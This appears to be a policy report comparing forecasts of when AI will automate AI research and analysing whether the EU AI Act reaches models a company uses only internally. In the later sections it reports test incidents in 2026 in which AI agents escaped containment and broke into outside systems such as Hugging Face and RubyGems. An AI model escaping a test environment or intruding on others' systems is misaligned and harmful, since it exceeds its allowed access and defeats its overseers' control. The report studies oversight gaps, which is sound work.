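In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI would be able to take over AI research in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They work with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. A panel of experts surveyed in spring 2026 put AGI at around 2050. Much of that gap is real disagreement, but some of it is because the two groups are dating different events.

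### What the forecasts date

| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work |
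| Superintelligence | AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual work |

AGI has no agreed definition, so it has no fixed place in this list.

An AI company could have an automated coder and still need people to decide which experiments are worth running. Forecasters call that skill "research taste", and it is the main difference between an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher. Both milestones are defined by a choice the company would make rather than by a test score, so outsiders could argue for months about whether a company had reached either one.

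### From *AI 2027* to the summer of 2026

*AI 2027* set three milestones in 2027: a superhuman coder in March, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. Its *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, while being much faster and cheaper. This definition is somewhat stricter than that of the later "automated coder".

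*AI 2027* tells a detailed story that its writers knew was unlikely to come true exactly. In the 2026 AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the scenario's pace was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. (A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.) By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and some of his co-authors expected the milestones later still.

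In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates. Isshiki (2026) gives the model's central values as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Kokotajlo's own median for the coder was late 2029. By April 2026 he had moved it to mid-2028 and Lifland had moved his to mid-2030, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

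In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) brought the dates forward a little more in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was now November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Their ranges are more informative than their medians. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of it arriving after October 2070.

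All these forecasts are conditional on AI companies going as fast as technically feasible. A pause, a strict new law or an agreement among the companies to slow down would make the real dates later. This condition matters more than it did a year ago because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

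### How do they arrive at a date?

The oldest of the group's three methods extrapolates the length of tasks that AI can complete, using measurements by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley. Suppose the best models could do 16-hour tasks in March 2026. If that length doubled every four months, by June 2028 they could do tasks of about 1,700 hours, or some ten months of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, they could do tasks of about 230 hours, or six weeks.

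This method's weakness is that nobody knows what task length would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. The forecasters also disagree about how much the doublings will speed up.

They now prefer a second method, based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Their simplest version assumes that the extra speed, meaning the uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate:

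months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. These figures give a date of May 2028, about 21 months later (5 × log₂(19)). His overall median is six months earlier, probably in part because the full model also includes AI speeding up its own development.

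The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which is poorly known. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees gave answers averaging 4. If the true figure in August was 1.2, the same formula would give May 2029 instead of May 2028.

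The third method uses revenue, on the reasonable assumption that customers' spending roughly reflects how much useful work the models do. All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Each author then weighted the methods and used judgement to adjust the result. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had already said that the group's overall views were based only partly on modelling and also on intuition.

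### What changed in November 2026?

The main cause of the November forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their best estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They thought the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

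METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times, the figure that Lifland and colleagues used. This figure surprised them, because less than three months earlier even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

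The group had estimated in August that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, but by the same measure it was now five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Most of the simple extrapolations used to get new dates gave results between July 2027 and mid-2028. Among the many runs of the full model, those that matched METR's figure gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher.

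That last result deserves little weight. The surviving runs had very low probability under the model, and its developers could not say with confidence why it had been wrong. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. The agreement between the simple methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from one company, some of it reported by the company's staff.

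The METR report also has a weakness, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement as a result.

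According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

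Some people who take short timelines seriously think the reaction went too far. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The evidence seems to support his view better than a confident forecast of 2027. METR's estimate is good evidence that AI research has sped up at Anthropic, but weaker evidence about how long the speed-up will keep growing.

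### Other dates around 2028

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a company target rather than a forecast, and when chief executive Sam Altman announced it in October 2025, he said OpenAI might "totally fail". OpenAI has an interest in sounding ambitious to investors, but it can also direct a large research budget at the goal, so the date is some evidence of what it will attempt.

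In a September 2026 paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki and other researchers gave a similar date, writing that some tentative extrapolations suggested AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Hinton and Bengio are two of the most cited researchers in the field and have warned about its dangers for years, while Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Their agreement is notable, but it probably rests on much the same trend in task length that other forecasters use, so it is not really separate evidence.

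Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI", which Amodei describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, will arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. The safety organisation Redwood Research argued that this was unlikely in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published before the November evidence. Even under the AI Futures Project's new forecast, that date is not likely.

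### Why do others expect it later?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people whose past predictions were unusually accurate), published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

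An 80% chance of AGI this century and a conditional median of 2050 imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, so the panel's unconditional median is later than 2050. But the panel's definition of AGI is demanding. The AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so an AI that was much better than people at AI research but worse than a good family lawyer would not qualify.

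Someone could therefore expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI by this definition in 2050. Short-timeline forecasters would find that combination strange, because they think a superhuman AI researcher would quickly build systems that could also do the lawyer's job. The panel answered before the METR report, and the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

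Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, fall in between. In late July 2026, its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To meet the second definition, a system must be able to assemble a complicated model car as well as do intellectual work. Its makers must also announce it publicly, so a secret system that automated research but could not control a robot would not count.

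Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said in January 2026 that AI performance is uneven and that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require AI to have far more practical skill in messy, real situations. He also expects real-world inertia to delay any complete change in society. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays these remarks from the Guardian, also quotes Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who said the term AGI means less now that existing systems are already fairly general.

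The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the argument from inertia more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations took decades to reorganise around electricity and will need a long time to absorb AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This is a strong objection to forecasts of sudden economic change, but a weaker one to forecasts of automated AI research, because an AI company can use its own model as soon as it works, without waiting for customers, licences or regulators.

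Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks that systems trained mainly to predict text do not learn how the physical world works or how to plan in it, and that human-level AI will need a different design. If he is right, general human-level intelligence could be far away. But an AI might not need to understand the physical world very well to write and test software, so his argument is also compatible with an early automated coder.

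The objection most relevant to automated research is that faster coding may not mean faster progress, because experiments still take time and scarce chips. The November evidence partly supports this. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's employees estimated its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that the company's progress had only doubled. METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence, but even if they were three times too high, most of the individual gain would not have shown up in the company's progress.

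Measured uplift has also fallen short of predictions in the past. Before the METR report, the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the forecasters' own estimate of uplift was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted for that point. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue was by then higher than the scenario had predicted. Measured uplift is a poor basis for predicting a particular month, because it can look far behind schedule and then five months ahead within about a year.

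### How long from the first sign to much stronger systems?

"Takeoff speed" means how quickly AI goes from automating research to being far more capable than people. For a regulator, it may matter more than the date of the first milestone. If an automated coder arrived in 2028, ten years of steady progress afterward would leave time to write new rules, but superintelligence within a year would leave almost none.

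Estimates of the time between capability jumps differ widely. *AI 2027* had nine months between its superhuman coder and superintelligence. In the December 2025 model, the central values for these milestones were 38 months apart. In August the group changed the model to account for having to train a new AI before better methods have any effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The November forecast is fast again. It puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gives a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, which would be only months later.

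METR (2025) noted that in some economic models, many years' worth of progress happens within months once AI automates AI research, while other researchers doubt that the effect would be so dramatic.

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the efficiency of AI software also doubles the research workforce. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Then:

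time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, but more time if *r* is below 1, even with an ever-growing workforce of AI researchers. The table shows how long ten doublings would take, making the software about a thousand times as efficient, if the first takes four months.

| Value of *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
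|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 13 months |
| 1 | The same | 3 years and 4 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | About 18 years |

The calculation leaves out the need for chips, which would slow progress, and the arrival of more and better chips, which would speed it up. Estimates of *r* based on past progress fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. A takeoff driven by better software alone is often called a "software-only singularity". A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues cite, predicts that if one happens, superintelligence would arrive in around a year.

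The first sign of a large capability jump may have come on 17 November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "High" means that the model helps each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. The next level, "Critical", covers fully automated AI research, or a sustained fivefold acceleration in progress compared with 2024. OpenAI has not said how long it expects the move from "High" to "Critical" to take.

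### The forecasts side by side

The ranges for the August forecasts run from a 10% to a 90% chance that the event has happened.

| Source | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median or central date | Range or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superhuman coder; superintelligence | March 2027; December 2027 | A story, faster than its authors' medians |
| AI Futures model, from Isshiki | December 2025 | Automated coder; superintelligence | May 2031; July 2034 | Central values only |
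| Kokotajlo, from the AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Previously late 2029 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | None given here |
| Kokotajlo, from Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead, from Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
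| Lifland, from Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | No single date | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | After 2027 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
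| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, not a forecast |
| Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and others | September 2026 | Automation of research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 | "Tentative" extrapolations |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI; first general AI system | August 2028; October 2032 | The later date requires robotics |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | AGI, by its demanding definition | 2050 for experts; 2047 for superforecasters | If AGI arrives before 2100 |

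## Do the rules reach a model before it is released?

The rules apply to a model before release if its developer intends to sell it, although the AI Office gets the first detailed account only around release day. It is unclear whether they apply to a model that a company keeps for itself. The AI Act's articles do not mention the internal use of models, no court has ruled on the question, and Commission officials have given answers that are hard to reconcile.

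Whether the rules apply before release may matter more than how the dates compare. The Commission has had its enforcement powers since August 2026, but if a developer's duties begin only when it offers a model to customers, those powers would not cover an unreleased model doing research inside the company in 2027.

### How long do the best models stay inside the company?

In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain puts each new model to work on its own research before anyone outside can use it.

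| Model | At work inside OpenBrain | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Early 2026, with a cheaper version in late 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | None |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | July 2027, as the smaller Agent-3-mini |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | None before the story splits into two endings |

Agent-1 reaches customers within months. OpenBrain then holds Agent-2 back, officially because it is dangerous but mainly because the company wants it for research. From January to July 2027, the newest OpenBrain model available to the public is a version of Agent-1. During that time, the company moves from Agent-2 to Agent-3, its superhuman coder.

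According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. GPT-4 could do very little AI research, so the delay made little difference to regulators.

### What does the Act exempt?

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use, including the supplier's own use in the EU.

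Lawmakers explained in recital 25 (reproduced in the AI Act Explorer) that they did not want to undermine research. They expressly included product-oriented research, so the exemption covers a company developing its next commercial model as well as a university running an experiment. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) interprets the exemption as giving companies relative freedom to experiment, provided the product complies once they sell it.

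The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out unreleased research models and prototypes. Under recital 97, the duties for models should also not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

A company that wanted to avoid AI Office oversight of a research model would cite these passages first, but each has limits. If the model wrote most of the code for the company's next commercial model, the company would struggle to call that work inessential to its products. Directly after the exception for internal use, Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which suggests that lawmakers did not want the exception to cover the most capable models. However, the word "relevant"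 is open to interpretation, and a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain.

Under Recital 25, any AI system used to carry out research stays subject to the Act unless the system exists only for scientific research. The exemption therefore protects research *on* an AI system much better than research *with* one. An automated coder would involve both, since the company would be improving it while relying on it to do the work.

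### What suggests that the duties start earlier?

Some duties appear to apply before a model is released, since the notice under Article 52 can be due before training starts. Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use.

The Commission's guidelines go further, applying the duties from the large pre-training run through all later development, deployment and use, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). The Commission confirmed this to Soares in September 2026, saying that the duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Signatories of the Code's safety chapter also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they have found its systemic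 risks acceptable.

All this fits reasonably well with the exemption if the company intends to sell the model. The company must assess risks during development because it will have to answer for that assessment at release, and the notice comes early so that the AI Office can prepare. This explanation does not imply that a company must report on a model it never sells.

Much would then depend on the company's intentions, which are hard to prove. A company might plan a release, send the notice and later decide not to release the model. Another might say from the start that its model is only for research, and send no notice. The second company would have told the AI Office less, even if its model were just as capable.

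The Commission's case is strongest when the internal model is an improved version of one already on sale. The guidelines count the two as one model, and the exemption in Article 2(8) ends once a model reaches the market. On this reading, the exemption does not cover the improved version, even before its release. The Code supports this reading, because a Model Report must describe the versions that a company sells "and/or" uses.

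The broad definition of a model that may give some new releases extra time until August 2027 also helps the Commission apply the rules to versions a company has not released. It does not help if the company starts a new pre-training run and does not release the resulting model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day. The guidelines would treat all those updates as one model, but would count Agent-2 as part of Agent-1 only if both came from the same pre-training run.

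### Apollo Research's case for covering internal use

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has made the most detailed case that the Act can cover internal use. Its summary, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), still calls the matter an "open question". Pistillo's full memorandum treats AI systems and general-purpose models separately.

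For AI systems, he finds four possible routes in Article 2, which defines the Act's scope.

| Who or what Article 2 covers | How it could include a system used only by its developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers putting AI systems into service | The definition includes a developer's own use in the EU | The company can keep the system out of its EU offices |
| Developers placing AI systems on the market | Supplying a system for the company's own business could be a commercial activity | It stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" |
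| Users of AI systems in the EU | Staff in a European office count as users | It does not cover staff in California |
| Foreign systems whose output is used in the EU | An American company might send the system's research results to European staff | The company can keep the results at home |

The best of these is "putting into service", because its definition includes "own use". Wernick and Meding also read the term as covering in-house systems. Pistillo himself has doubts about stretching "placing on the market" this far, because the two terms would then mean nearly the same thing.

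Even if the Commission won on all four points, it would learn little about a jump in capability. The Act's heavy duties for AI systems apply to listed uses such as recruitment and border control, and the list does not include writing code for an AI company. The duties to give notice, assess systemic risk and report serious incidents apply to models rather than AI systems.

Models are harder to bring in, because Article 2 covers them only when a company places them on the market and does not mention putting them into service. Pistillo gets around this as follows:

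1. The models that leading companies use internally are mostly general-purpose models, and often their best ones.
2. To do useful research, a model needs tools, permissions and access to computers, so the company builds it into an AI system.
3. The company puts that system into service when its staff start to use it.
4. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system, and puts the system into service, should be considered to have placed the model on the market.
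5. The duties for models therefore apply from that moment.

The claims about how companies use their models are convincing. Companies automate research with systems built around a model, rather than by typing questions into the model alone. Pistillo's example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Google has used it to improve its data centres, its chip design and the training of the Gemini models it runs on.

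The third step depends on where the model is used, because putting into service means use "in the Union". Pistillo concedes that it is unclear how courts will interpret that phrase. A company that gave its best model only to staff in San Francisco would have good grounds to reject the whole argument. It might restrict access this way for security reasons alone, just as OpenBrain limits knowledge of Agent-2 to a small group.

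The fourth step relies on only part of a recital. Recital 97 also contains the exception for purely internal processes, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote but doesn't answer directly. The exception weakens his case only somewhat, because lawmakers would not have needed it if internal use could never count as placing on the market. But it does mean that internal use counts only sometimes. Pistillo also relies on the Commission's guidelines, which list internal use as an example of placing on the market, but only for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

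Elsewhere in the memorandum, Pistillo rejects a broad interpretation of another recital because a recital cannot override the Act's articles. A developer's lawyers would make the same objection to his use of recital 97, since the Act defines placing on the market as supply on the EU market. He can reply that the Court of Justice lets recitals clarify an article. A court would then have to decide whether recital 97 clarifies the definition or extends it, and it seems closer to extending it.

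Pistillo's last argument is that excluding internal models would be strange, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weak models but not those built on the strongest. This is a fair point about what the law should be, but it is less persuasive as a reading of the current law, because the Act requires very little of most internal systems anyway.

### Is automated AI research "scientific"?

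If internal use does fall under the Act, a company could still rely on Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific ...".

Pistillo considers this exception narrow. A model that a company also sells, or uses in its legal department, has more than one purpose. The Act also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research without defining either, so he borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. Under REACH, scientific research is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up production in a factory counts as product-oriented. By analogy, training a small, deliberately flawed model to study how it misbehaves would be scientific, but using a model to build the next commercial one would not.

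The comparison makes sense, but the Commission does not have to follow a chemicals law. Pistillo notes that "scientific research" is a broad term in EU data-protection law and includes technological development and privately funded work. Wernick and Meding report that some commentators would count the work of company units such as Google Health as scientific research in some circumstances. Wernick and Meding also warn against reading the exemptions so generously that companies escape their duties.

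Their main worry is that academics could trigger the Act's duties simply by publishing a model alongside a paper. Interpreting the exemptions narrowly does create that risk, but the Commission could avoid most of it by concentrating on models in the systemic-risk class, which hardly any university can afford to train.

A company might also put a general-purpose model into a system it built only for scientific work. The exemption covers "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo leaves open whether both must qualify.

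The Commission says the duties start with pre-training, but Apollo Research interprets the Act as excluding training and testing until a company begins to use the model internally. Apollo's interpretation would still make a large difference to reporting, because the Code's deadline for a Model Report depends on when a company places the model on the market. If internal use counted as placing it on the market, OpenBrain would owe a report on Agent-2 in January 2027; otherwise it would never owe one.

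The memorandum shows that a company cannot safely assume its internal models are exempt, but it does not show that a court would agree they are covered. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly concludes that what stays in-house may still be within the Act's scope.

### The dispute over the summer's incidents

The Commission's cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may partly decide whether the rules reach a model before it is released, because the agents that broke into other organisations' systems in summer 2026 were taking part in tests. According to Andrš, OpenAI's technical report attributes the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack to an "internal-only research model".

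Constantin reported that lawyers argue the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market.

A Commission official took a position between the two. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports the official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Consistent with this, Bloomberg reports that the Commission asked both companies whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

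The official's position is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that duties run from pre-training. It is also hard to find support for it in the Act, because a company places a model on the market by supplying it commercially, and a model that breaks into somebody's server has not been supplied to anyone. Gori compared the situation to the EU's product liability law, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asked whether an AI company should only have to say it never wanted the escape, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

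The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which Wernick and Meding explain means testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A planned trial in a hospital would count as real-world testing, but a test that was supposed to stay contained probably would not.

There is a firmer basis for the view, described by Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents were a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 covers risks from development, and both companies have systemic-risk models on the market. If the model in the test was a version of one of those, or if the company later released it, the Commission can ask whether the company properly assessed the risk of an escape. The companies have the better argument if it was a research model that is never put on the market.

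Whether an incident is reportable could depend on the same distinction. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Commission seems to take a broad view of what must be reported. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on a May incident in which models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

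The Commission learned of both companies' later incidents before the public did. Officials told reporters on 31 July that the companies had informed them "bilaterally", according to The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. These disclosures do not show that either company accepted a legal duty to report.

A rule that applies only once a model escapes would give little early warning, because a model could double the speed of a company's research without leaving its environment and never trigger the rule.

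The Commission's remedies are similarly limited, because it cannot restrict the availability of a model that nobody outside the company can use. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Such limits would be more useful than a recall against an internal model, if the Act applies to it at all.

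### Example: GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If OpenAI's researchers kept using the model but OpenAI never sold it, what would the AI Office receive?

Whether the rules reach GPT-6.1 Astra before its release depends partly on how OpenAI made it. It could be a further-trained version of GPT-6 Astra, which has been on the EU market since 3 September, or it could come from a new pre-training run. OpenAI has not published which, and the name suggests further training but does not prove it. If it was a new run, the answer also depends on whether internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

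| Document | Further training of GPT-6 Astra | New run; internal use does not count | New run; internal use counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 52 notice | None; GPT-6 Astra's notice covers it | Probably due before the planned release, if training passed 10^25 operations | Due |
| Safety framework | No new document unless OpenAI changes it | The same | The same |
| Model Report | An update to GPT-6 Astra's report | None | A full report, around the start of internal use |
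| Serious incident report | Due if the model contributes to serious harm | Disputed | Due if the model contributes to serious harm |

If GPT-6.1 Astra is a version of GPT-6 Astra, the AI Office should hear about it, though not necessarily soon. Its failure in internal safety tests might undermine OpenAI's safety justification and so require an updated report, but OpenAI could argue that the justification concerned the version on sale, which had not changed. If no updated report were required, the next fixed date would be the six-monthly update on 3 March 2027, about five months after OpenAI shelved the release.

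The release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November probably brought this update forward. If GPT-6.2 Astra also counts as the same model, OpenAI had to update the report before selling it in the EU, and the update had to describe the other versions in use. The AI Office may therefore have learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI released its successor. If OpenAI had stopped releasing models, as OpenBrain does for six months, it would not have had to update the report until March.

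If GPT-6.1 Astra was a new training run, the Office would have much less information. OpenAI was planning to release the model, so it probably had to notify the Office while training was still under way. Once OpenAI cancelled the release, it would not have to submit a Model Report. The Office would know from the notice that a large model existed, and could have learned from the newspapers that it had failed its tests.

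If OpenAI had intended from the start to keep the model for research, it could dispute even the duty to notify the Commission, arguing that a research model is not a general-purpose model under the Act's definition. The Commission could reply that Article 52 depends on training computation and has no exception for models that stay inside the company. That reply seems weaker if OpenAI used the model only for experiments, and stronger if OpenAI had come to use it in building its products.

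In either case, the Commission could send OpenAI a request for information. OpenAI has to provide the information that the Commission needs to assess whether GPT-6 Astra complies with the Act. The Model Report for GPT-6 Astra covers how OpenAI plans to develop the model, including with the help of other models. The Commission could therefore ask which models OpenAI now uses to do its research, and it would not first have to prove that the Act covers them. The Commission would find it harder to demand access to GPT-6.1 Astra for testing, and a refusal would probably end up in court.

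California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, avoids this problem by explicitly covering internal use. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to send the state a summary of those assessments, by default every three months. OpenAI may therefore have to report regularly to California on the risks from a model that it can argue falls outside the EU's rules.

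## Which parts of the regime will be working before the forecast jumps?

If AI takes over the coding at a leading company in 2027, the Commission will have its legal powers, regular reports from most leading developers and perhaps the results of its first model tests. It probably won't have fined anyone for a safety failure. A court is unlikely to rule on such a fine before the 2030s, and by then most short-timeline forecasts will have come true or failed.

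### Five tests of maturity

A law can be in force for years before it changes what companies do. The table lists five tests for the EU's regime, roughly in order of difficulty, and its status on each as of early December 2026.

| Test | Position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's powers are in force | Reached, though earlier models have more time to comply | 2 August 2026; 2 August 2027 for earlier models |
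| Every leading developer reports regularly | Signatories of the Code's safety chapter have promised to; Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not | Unknown |
| Outside or official evaluators check the reports | The Commission has announced no evaluation | Expected from 2027 |
| A developer corrects a defect under a binding order or commitment | The Commission has announced neither | Projected: spring 2027 to spring 2028 |
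| A court upholds a sanction | There is no sanction yet | Projected: 2032 or 2033, or 2035 to 2036 after a final appeal |

The scientific panel, which can send alerts to the AI Office, is also in place, with its full 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Regular reporting is harder to judge, because the Office does not publish what each developer has submitted. Meta's absence from the Code has mattered more since October, when, according to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen listed Meta and Google DeepMind among the organisations that had lost control of AI agents. The Commission could set Meta a reporting timetable through repeated requests for information, but until it does, Meta reports mostly at its own discretion.

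The checking of reports has barely begun. The closest thing so far is METR's eleven-week study of a single company, Anthropic, which consented to it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to negotiate for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, a model that the US government had largely kept from spreading abroad, according to La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* An unnamed European official expected this to happen again.

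The Commission can now set a deadline for access to a model and fine a developer that misses it. But if the US government forbids the developer to share the model, the developer will have to defy one of them, and an American company would probably rather pay the fine.

The Office is at least hiring people who know the work. It has taken on independent researchers, including some from METR, according to 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна*, which relays an analysis by Politico. The final access rules also spell out the kinds of access, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) argued in April, when the rules were still a draft, would help the Commission detect systemic risks. The EU plans to have new testing capacity in 2027, so a first official evaluation seems likely that year, but routine checks of every developer's reports seem unlikely.

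### When could the first order, fine and judgment come?

All the projections start from the date the Commission opens proceedings, which is unconfirmed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission may do so in December 2026 or wait until January 2027.

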